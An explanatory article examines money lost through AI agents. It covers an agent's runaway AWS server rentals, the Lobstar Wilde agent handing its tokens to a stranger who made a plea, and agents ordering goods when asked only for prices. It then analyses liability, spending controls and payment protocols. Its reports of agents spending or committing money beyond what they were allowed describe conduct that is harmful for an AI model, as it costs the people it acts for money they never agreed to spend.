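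| Hour | Sets running | Cost of that hour | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $22 | $22 |
| 6 | 6 | $132 | $462 |
| 12 | 12 | $264 | $1,716 |
| 18 | 18 | $396 | $3,762 |
| 24 | 24 | $528 | $6,600 |

The total is close to the real bill, and about three quarters of it comes from the second half of the day. If the operator had checked the account after six hours, the loss would have been $462.

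The operator asked DN42's mailing list for cryptocurrency donations to cover the full bill, and the volunteers refused. AWS later reduced the bill by 71 per cent to $1,894, according to the operator.

The evidence for the sums is weaker than the evidence for the agent's behaviour. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, points out that outsiders can't check the original request or the message about the bill. Both sums come from the operator, who had a reason to exaggerate the first while asking for donations. One volunteer had suspected a scam from the start. But someone trying to collect $6,531 would have had little reason to announce that AWS had waived most of it.

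InfoQ reports that the operator had given the agent full access to AWS, and no published instruction mentions a budget. This evidence suggests that the agent was allowed to rent the first five servers, though on very bad terms. The later sets look like a mistake in quantity, since nothing in the agent's plan called for more than one set.

### Why an alert is not a cap

A budget alert tells the account holder that spending has passed a threshold but, unlike a spending cap, does not stop the spending. An alert therefore works only if someone reads it in time, and late billing figures from cloud providers make that harder.

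According to AWS documentation quoted by Logan Kelly, its budget tool updates up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. In the example above, spending passes $100 during the third hour. If the next update comes 12 hours later, the total is $2,640 when the alert goes out. Kelly notes that the DN42 operator may not have set up any alert, so the case doesn't show that an alert failed.

InfoQ describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude models. The attackers spent the money, so this wasn't an AI agent's mistake, but late cost figures also made it hard for the agency to see the charge in time.

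AWS can also respond automatically when spending reaches a threshold, for example by blocking the creation of new resources. But these responses rely on the same delayed figures as the alerts, and blocking new resources leaves existing servers running.

Controls on individual requests work faster than controls based on the bill. A company can forbid an agent's account from launching expensive types of server, or set a quota on how many it can run. AWS logs each launch within minutes, so a launch alert could have reached the DN42 operator on the first day, before the card charges did. These controls don't cap total spending, because even a small server costs money for as long as it runs.

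AWS has announced a real cap on language model spending. Bedrock Gateway, described in Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*, gives each user or application a dollar budget and checks it before a request reaches a model. It could have limited a bill for model use such as the agency's, but not the DN42 bill, which was for servers.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Lobstar Wilde was a cryptocurrency trading agent built by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who blogs as pashpashpash. On 20 February 2026, according to ForkLog, he gave it a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, called LOBSTAR after the agent. They gave the agent 5 per cent of the tokens and arranged for its wallet to receive fees.

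Two days later, an X user called "treasure David" asked the agent for 4 SOL, worth about $310. He claimed his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed treatment. The agent sent him all the LOBSTAR tokens it had, 52.4 million.

BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) summarises Pash's explanation that the agent lost the record of its conversation in a crash, then failed to account for the tokens it already held when it tried to make a small donation. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) adds that the agent mistook its entire holding for tokens it had recently bought.

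BlockEden.xyz also reports a competing explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and misplaced the decimal point. This fits less well, because accidentally multiplying the donation by 1,000 would have produced the agent's exact balance only by coincidence. An agent that mistook its balance for a small recent purchase and gave that away would have sent the whole balance, as this one did.

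The agent made the transfer because of a stranger's plea, but nearly all of the loss came from its mistake about the quantity. COIN360 reports that the agent already sent small tips to users occasionally, so a small gift may have been acceptable to Pash. According to 36Crypto, the agent said afterwards that it had intended to send a small amount. If so, the plea explains a gift of roughly $310, and the agent's mistake about its balance explains the rest. A more sceptical agent would have refused the stranger, but it could have made the same error when tipping someone who deserved it.

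### Paper value and sale value

Most reports value the tokens at either $250,000 or about $441,000. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* gives the lower figure for when the transfer happened and says the value later rose above $420,000. COIN360 gives $441,780 for when the transfer happened. The reports agree more closely on the recipient's proceeds from selling tokens, about $40,000.

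The larger figures are paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. That price may come from a trade of a few dollars, and a large sale pushes it down. On one common type of cryptocurrency exchange, sellers trade with a shared pool that holds both the token and a more established currency. Ignoring fees, a seller receives

proceeds = *V* × *D* ÷ (*D* + *V*)

where *V* is the paper value of the tokens sold and *D* is the value of the established currency in the pool. If the pool held $48,000, tokens with a paper value of $250,000 would sell for about $40,000, while tokens with a paper value of $310 would sell for about $308. The $48,000 is an assumption chosen to match the reported sale, but it shows how a holding can be worth a quarter of a million dollars on paper when buyers have much less money to offer.

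Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the recipient sold only some of the tokens, for $40,000. If so, he still had the rest, which were also worth something. But $40,000 is a better guide to the loss than the paper value of $250,000, because the agent couldn't have sold all its tokens at the paper price either. The agent had also paid nothing for them.

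HODL FM reports that the price of LOBSTAR rose from $0.0038 to around $0.011 after the incident, and that some users suspected a publicity stunt, though nothing public confirms this. If the agent's wallet was still receiving fees from trading in the token, the attention may have brought in enough fees to recover part of the loss.

Pash had no way to undo the transfer. AWS could cut the DN42 bill because it had sold the service and billed for it, but no company can reverse a payment on a public blockchain.

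### What limits and delays would have changed

The table shows three controls applied to the two losses: a limit of $500 per transaction, a cap of $1,000 per day, and a 24-hour delay before a payment becomes final. The cloud bill is the invented example of $6,600, and each new set of servers counts as one transaction at its hourly price. For the transfer, the wallet's software is assumed to value every token at its latest price.

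| Control | Loss on the cloud bill | Loss on the token transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6,600 | $250,000 on paper, or about $40,000 in a sale |
| $500 per transaction | $6,600, because each new set costs only $22 an hour | $0, because the wallet refuses the transfer |
| $1,000 per day | $1,000 if the cap shuts the servers down, or $4,290 if it only blocks new ones | $0, because the wallet refuses the transfer |
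| 24-hour delay | $6,600, because the servers run before anyone pays | $0 if Pash cancels in time, otherwise the full loss |

Cloud customers pay some time after they use a server, which was part of the problem for the DN42 operator. A delay before each launch would have been more useful, provided the operator received a list of pending launches.

If the wallet had refused the transfer, the agent could have tried again with smaller amounts, and only the daily cap would have held the total to $1,000. Both limits would also have had to cover the LOBSTAR tokens, because a limit on SOL alone would have let the whole transfer through. A similar gap let Annica Benning's agent buy a bikini with store credit, since only card payments required her approval.

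Each control makes an agent less useful. With a limit of $500 per transaction, Lobstar Wilde would have needed at least 100 trades to invest its $50,000. With a cap of $1,000 per day, it would have needed 50 days. A 24-hour delay would make most trading pointless because the price could change a lot before the trade went through. Someone would also have to review the pending payments every day.

Pash could have avoided most of these costs by limiting gifts but not trades, since the agent gets something back in a trade. A $500 limit on transfers to other people's wallets would have allowed the $310 donation and blocked the larger one the agent actually made.

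The most effective cap on cloud spending, which shuts down servers, is also the most disruptive because it can destroy unfinished work or take a website offline when it has the most visitors. If several programs share an account, a cap on the account stops all of them, which is one reason to give each agent its own account, as InfoQ recommends. For the DN42 scan, even a $20 cap would have caused the operator little disruption, since a $5 server could have done the work.

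After stopping the agent, the operator promised to start a smaller one with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. The restricted key could have prevented another large bill if it blocked the agent from renting servers. The scanning limit would have protected the other members' connections but would not have limited charges to the operator's card.

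## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

AWS waived most of the DN42 bill, and nobody could reverse the Lobstar Wilde transfer. Most people who use a shopping agent fall between these two cases, because they pay by card and can complain to the card issuer, the shop and the company behind the agent. Their chances of getting the money back depend largely on whether the payment was unauthorised, or authorised but for the wrong thing.

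### Unauthorised and mistaken payments

Suppose Ben, in Ohio, asks his agent to buy a bag of cat food and it buys dog food. Ben wanted the agent to pay the shop, so he authorised the payment even though he got the wrong product. He would bear the cost unless the shop took the food back or someone had promised to cover such mistakes. If a thief had used Ben's card number to buy the same dog food, the payment would be unauthorised, and the card issuer or the shop would normally bear the cost.

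This division makes sense for human helpers, because a bank can watch for thieves but can't know what Ben told a helper, and Ben chose the helper.

An agent that places an order when its principal asked only for information, as in the egg purchase, doesn't quite fit the description of a helper or a thief. The principal gave it access but never agreed to any payment.

### Credit cards and bank transfers in the United States

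The US rules on credit cards are in Regulation Z, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official comments. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder then owes at most $50, or nothing if the person ordered online using only details from the card, such as its number and expiry date.

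Apparent authority exists when a principal's behaviour gives an outsider good reason to believe that someone has permission to act for the principal, whatever the two have agreed in private. If Ben has often sent his neighbour to a shop to charge things to his account, the shop can reasonably assume that the neighbour still has permission after Ben has withdrawn it. State law determines whether a person had authority of any kind.

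Under the comments, a cardholder who gives someone, such as a relative or colleague, a card and authority to make purchases is also liable if that person exceeds the authority. This remains true until the cardholder tells the card issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, only actual authority counts, which favours the customer. But a transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it an "access device", which is a card, code or other way into the account. According to the comments, a customer whose helper exceeds the authority given is "fully liable" until the customer notifies the bank.

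The CFPB explains in its FAQ that a transfer is unauthorised if a third party made it with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained by fraud. Similar scams could therefore have different results. If a swindler tricks Ben's agent into revealing his bank login and then transfers $500, the transfer is probably unauthorised. But if the swindler persuades the agent to send the $500, Ben's bank can argue that the transfer came from a helper Ben had given access to.

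### Contracts made by electronic agents

The payment rules determine what a customer owes the bank or card issuer, while contract law determines whether the customer owes the shop anything. The main statute for electronic contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. The law firm Proskauer notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

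Under the UETA, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. A program can also form one with a person. The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. One of their examples is a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory information. Such a program can do only what its settings allow. The drafters expected that later software might learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

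The UETA lets a person undo some errors. Suppose Ben orders by hand and types 10 bags instead of 1, and the shop's website accepts the order without showing him a page where he could correct it. He can cancel if he promptly tells the shop, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the food, and hasn't used or benefited from any of it. *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* is West Virginia's version of this rule.

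The rule would not help Ben if his agent typed the 10, because the comments limit it to errors made by individuals. The rule also doesn't apply if the shop offers a chance to correct the order, such as a confirmation page. Nearly every online shop has one, and an agent can click through it without its principal seeing it.

Errors by software usually fall under the general law of mistake. A buyer or seller who made a mistake can often escape the contract if the other side had reason to know about it. An Andon Labs agent added a Tesla Cybertruck to an order for $1. That case is easy because no customer could have believed the price was intended. Ben's case is much harder because an order for one bag of cat food looks normal to a pet shop.

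### A request for a price that becomes an order

Suppose Ben has an account with an online pet shop and his card is on file. He gives his agent the login and asks, "What would a large bag of the usual food cost with delivery?" The agent orders the bag, and the shop charges Ben's card $64. Ben notices the charge the same day and leaves the parcel unopened.

The agent had no permission to buy anything, but the only evidence of this is Ben's message to the agent. The shop and the card issuer have seen a valid login, a saved card and an order for a product he has bought before.

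The shop can argue that the contract binds Ben because his tool placed the order from his account. Ben can reply that the UETA's comments describe a computer acting within limits its owner set, and that he set none for buying because he didn't ask for a purchase. The error rule doesn't help him, and the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake. The shop therefore probably has the better argument, although it may take back an unopened bag.

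If Ben paid by credit card, he has to show that the payment was unauthorised use, which requires a person other than the cardholder. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. If the same definition applies to credit cards and the agent is only a tool, the issuer can argue that Ben made the payment himself. Ben can answer that the company running the agent is an organisation and made the payment through its software.

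Ben must then address whether the agent had authority to make purchases. The comment about helpers applies to someone who has that authority, and he gave the agent none. The issuer may claim that the agent had apparent authority because Ben gave it a login that works at the checkout. But the shop thought it was dealing with Ben, so it can hardly have relied on the agent's authority.

With a debit card, who pays depends on whether Ben gave the agent an access device, rather than on apparent authority. He didn't hand over his bank card or PIN, but the pet shop login let the agent take money from his bank account through the saved card, so a bank could call the login an "other means of access".

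| How Ben paid | How the rules are read | What Ben loses |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Unauthorised, and the rule for online orders applies | $0 |
| Credit card | Unauthorised, but the rule for online orders doesn't cover a saved card | $50 |
| Credit card | Authorised, because the agent had apparent authority or was only Ben's tool | $64 |
| Debit card | The shop login is not an access device | Probably nothing, if he reports the charge promptly |
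| Debit card | The shop login is an access device that Ben provided | $64 |

If Ben fed his cat from the bag, he would have benefited from the purchase and would probably lose the whole $64 in every row.

The table has several rows because the regulations don't settle three points: whether software or its provider can be the "person" who makes a payment, whether a shop login is a means of access to a bank account, and whether an agent can have apparent authority when the shop doesn't know the agent exists. The comments give relatives and colleagues as examples of helpers and don't mention AI agents. A court or the CFPB could decide any of these points either way.

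The evidence would also count against Ben. An issuer must investigate before holding a cardholder liable, and the comments suggest comparing the purchase with earlier ones and checking the delivery address. These checks can expose a thief, but an agent with access to the cardholder's account will often choose a familiar product and send it to the right address, so the checks would suggest that Ben placed the order.

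Aaron Painter told Kiplinger that banks hold customers responsible for purchases made by an AI they authorised. His identity verification company, Nametag, may benefit from concern about this, but his description matches the rules on helpers. He recommends giving an agent read-only access or a separate account with a limited balance. Ben only wanted a price, so read-only access would have been enough and would have prevented the purchase.

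### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that someone used the customer's card or login doesn't necessarily prove consent. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused a lost or stolen card, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The United Kingdom kept similar rules after leaving the EU, with a limit of £35. The consent requirement helps a customer who asked an agent only for a price, but a bank could argue that sharing a login with the agent was grossly negligent. Lawmakers wrote these rules before agents could shop, so the outcome is uncertain. Consumers have a simpler remedy for most goods bought online from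 a business. They can cancel the contract within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, even if the agent's payment was authorised, though they might have to pay the return postage. This right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, such as eggs.

### When the agent speaks for the seller

A business can also be liable for what its own agent tells customers. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy excluded applications after travel.

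Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that another page had the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to trust.

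The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. It aimed to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement, because it did not find that the chatbot had made a contract at the lower fare. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should probably have been C$20 higher, because the tribunal made two C$10 errors in addition. It put the total for the two tickets at C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, and it made the other error when adding up the reduced fares.

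Compensation for relying on a false statement can be much less than compensation for a broken promise. An Andon Labs agent gave a customer $50,000 of store credit, which he paid for with part of the same credit. If a court treated this as misrepresentation, he would have little to claim, because he lost no money by believing the agent. He could claim more by showing that the agent had made a valid contract, but he had good reason to know that the price was a mistake.

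PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) says the Air Canada ruling established that companies are liable for statements their AI systems make on their behalf. That is too broad, because a small claims decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also relied on terms in its contract but didn't give the tribunal a copy, so a company with clear terms might do better.

A Chinese court reached a different result in a case where a chatbot promised a user money. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that a user surnamed Liang asked an AI platform about a university, and the chatbot gave the wrong location for its main campus. The chatbot insisted it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, if it was wrong. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan, according to SUD.UA's Russian-language report, *ИИ пообещал пользователю $14000, если его информация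 окажется фейком*. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI can't make a legally meaningful declaration of intent, so the chatbot's promise wasn't a binding offer from the developer. The court also found that the developer had met its duties by warning about possible errors. Neither side appealed.

The facts explain part of the difference. Air Canada's chatbot described the company's own fares to a customer who was about to buy a ticket, while in the Chinese case nobody would expect to receive $14,000 from a chatbot over the location of a campus. But the Chinese court's reasoning would also apply to ordinary sales. If no AI can express an intention to make a contract, a shop could refuse to honour even a reasonable price offered by its agent. Under the UETA, in contrast, the necessary intention comes from the person who programs and uses the software.

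Many disputes never reach a court. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a BMW dealer in Toronto that withdrew a chatbot's offer to buy back a car for $27,162.79, then honoured it after the broadcaster CBC asked about it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a chatbot that generated a code for an 80 per cent discount, although it had no authority to offer discounts. The customer paid a deposit on a large order and entered the code in the comments, but the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Publicity and the size of the discount may have influenced these outcomes more than the law did.

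Regulators can act even if no customer sues. Katie Hass, director of Utah's consumer protection division, said in KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices in the state.

The same questions arise when an agent makes a promise for a buyer, as in the Davos sponsorship. Since the UETA allows contracts between a program and a person, the organisers could have argued that Heyneman owed them 24,000 Swiss francs despite his instructions to the agent. He could have replied that they had no good reason to believe the agent could commit him to such a sum. There is no lawsuit in the published accounts, and a court might have applied Swiss law instead of the UETA.

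### What American Express has promised

In April 2026, American Express announced a guarantee that could cover mistakes by agents. Payments Dive reports that American Express claimed to be the first card company to offer one. Gebb, an American Express representative quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), said that a purchase where the agent made the error, rather than the cardholder or the shop, was a new situation that "has not been figured out".

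American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the main terms of the guarantee, which applies to the company's US credit cards. The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit, and the company must have received the customer's "authenticated purchase intent", a record of what the customer approved. If the purchase differs from this record, the customer must first try to return it where possible. American Express then covers the full amount and other reasonable charges directly caused by the error.

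A claim may fail if the intent the customer approved is subjective or impossible to verify, and the terms list "best" and "really nice" as examples. A customer who approved "a blue shirt, medium, under $30" could claim for a red shirt, but one who approved "a really nice shirt" might have a claim denied if they found the shirt ugly. American Express can also change the terms at any time.

The guarantee would probably not help Ben. It applies when a customer has authorised a registered agent to make a purchase, and he had not. His agent also used a card already on file with the shop, so American Express would see an ordinary charge with no record of his intent. He would have to use the normal dispute process, which remains available alongside the guarantee.

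American Express's cover for incorrect purchases by AI agents may not be in force yet. On its own page, the company says it will protect customers "in the future" and lists the technical specifications for registering agents as still under development. However, a company representative told This Week in Fintech that it had launched the protection, and Kiplinger advises readers that American Express is the only card provider that currently offers it. Anyone relying on the cover should check that it has started and that their agent is registered.

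Without such a guarantee, a buyer depends on the shop's return policy and on whatever the agent's provider has promised. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a proposal by researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two startups to make providers take on more of the risk. An agent's fee would stay in escrow until it has done the work. An agent that needs access to a customer's money would have to put up collateral, and an insurer could cover larger losses for a premium.

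The researchers acknowledge that pricing this risk is the main difficulty. Suppose an agent exchanges $10,000 for Canadian dollars. If one such task in 500 loses the full amount, the insurer has to charge more than $20 per task to break even, but if the rate is one in 50,000, just over 20 cents is enough. An insurer would need the failure rate to set the premium, and the published cases don't provide it.

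### A signed record for a shirt under $30

A guarantee based on what a customer intended requires proof of what the customer approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for payments by agents, is meant to provide that proof. It uses digital signatures, which let a company check who approved a record and whether anyone has changed it since.

Suppose Ben tells his agent, "Buy me a blue shirt, medium, for under $30 including delivery." In the version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

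1. The agent turns Ben's sentence into limits that software can check: one blue shirt, size medium, total under $30, valid until Friday. Ben approves them on his phone, which adds his signature. Google calls this record an intent mandate.
2. The agent finds a shirt for $24 with $4 delivery. The shop signs a description of the order and its $28 total, which becomes the cart mandate.
3. If Ben is available, he approves this order and signs it. If he isn't, the agent has to rely on the limits he signed earlier.
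4. Before taking payment, the shop checks Ben's signature and compares the order with what he approved. The card issuer receives a separate record showing that an agent was involved and whether Ben was present.
5. The companies keep their records in case Ben disputes the charge.

If delivery cost $8, the total would be $32 and the shop should refuse the order. But if the agent had recorded the limit as "shirt price under $30", the order would pass the check. Ben therefore has to read the structured version before he signs it. Keeping his original sentence also helps, because an investigator can then compare the two.

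Like a hard limit, the check doesn't depend on the agent retaining its instructions, because it happens at the shop. But it covers the product as well as the price.

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, August 2026), Luitel gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service can all have accurate records, but none of these yet shows that the charge belongs to the task in which the user ruled out a purchase.

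This can happen because many websites let a user approve an agent's access once and then give the agent a token, a piece of data that works like a temporary key. The token may still allow purchases weeks later, when the user only wants the agent to search.

Luitel suggests giving each task a signed rule and a random reference number that appears in every company's records. The shop would check the rule before accepting an order, so a rule against buying would stop the purchase even if the token allowed it. Each company would keep records that show whether they were later altered. The reference number should expire quickly, because otherwise companies could use it to track a customer.

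AP2 meets some of these requirements, but Luitel points out that it doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep their evidence. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would not expressly require records that link all the companies involved. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on how agents can prove their authority, but its February 2026 draft paper starts with agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents that deal with outside companies for later.

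The American Express terms, published four months before Luitel's article, partly settle who bears the loss by making the card company pay if a registered agent departs from the approved intent. A signed record might also matter under the UETA. If two parties agree to use a security procedure to detect errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Suppose Ben and the shop had agreed to check every order against his signed limits, and the shop skipped the check and charged him $45. Ben could argue that the order doesn't bind him, but a court would first have to accept that checking a customer's limits counts as such a procedure.

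### Permission for a bad purchase

A signed record can prove that Ben allowed his agent to spend up to $30 on a blue shirt, but not that the purchase was sensible. If the agent pays $28 for a shirt that another shop sells for $15, it has wasted $13 of Ben's money, but the signature is valid and the total is within his limit. The records would help the shop and the card issuer prove that Ben has no claim against them.

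The same is true if a seller uses fake reviews to persuade the agent to buy. Ben's limits don't cover reviews, so the order passes every check. He could add a rule that the agent must compare at least three shops, but the shop taking the order can't easily verify that the agent did so. He could also ask for "the best shirt under $30", which is closer to what he wants, but American Express gives "best" as an example of an intent too subjective for a claim.
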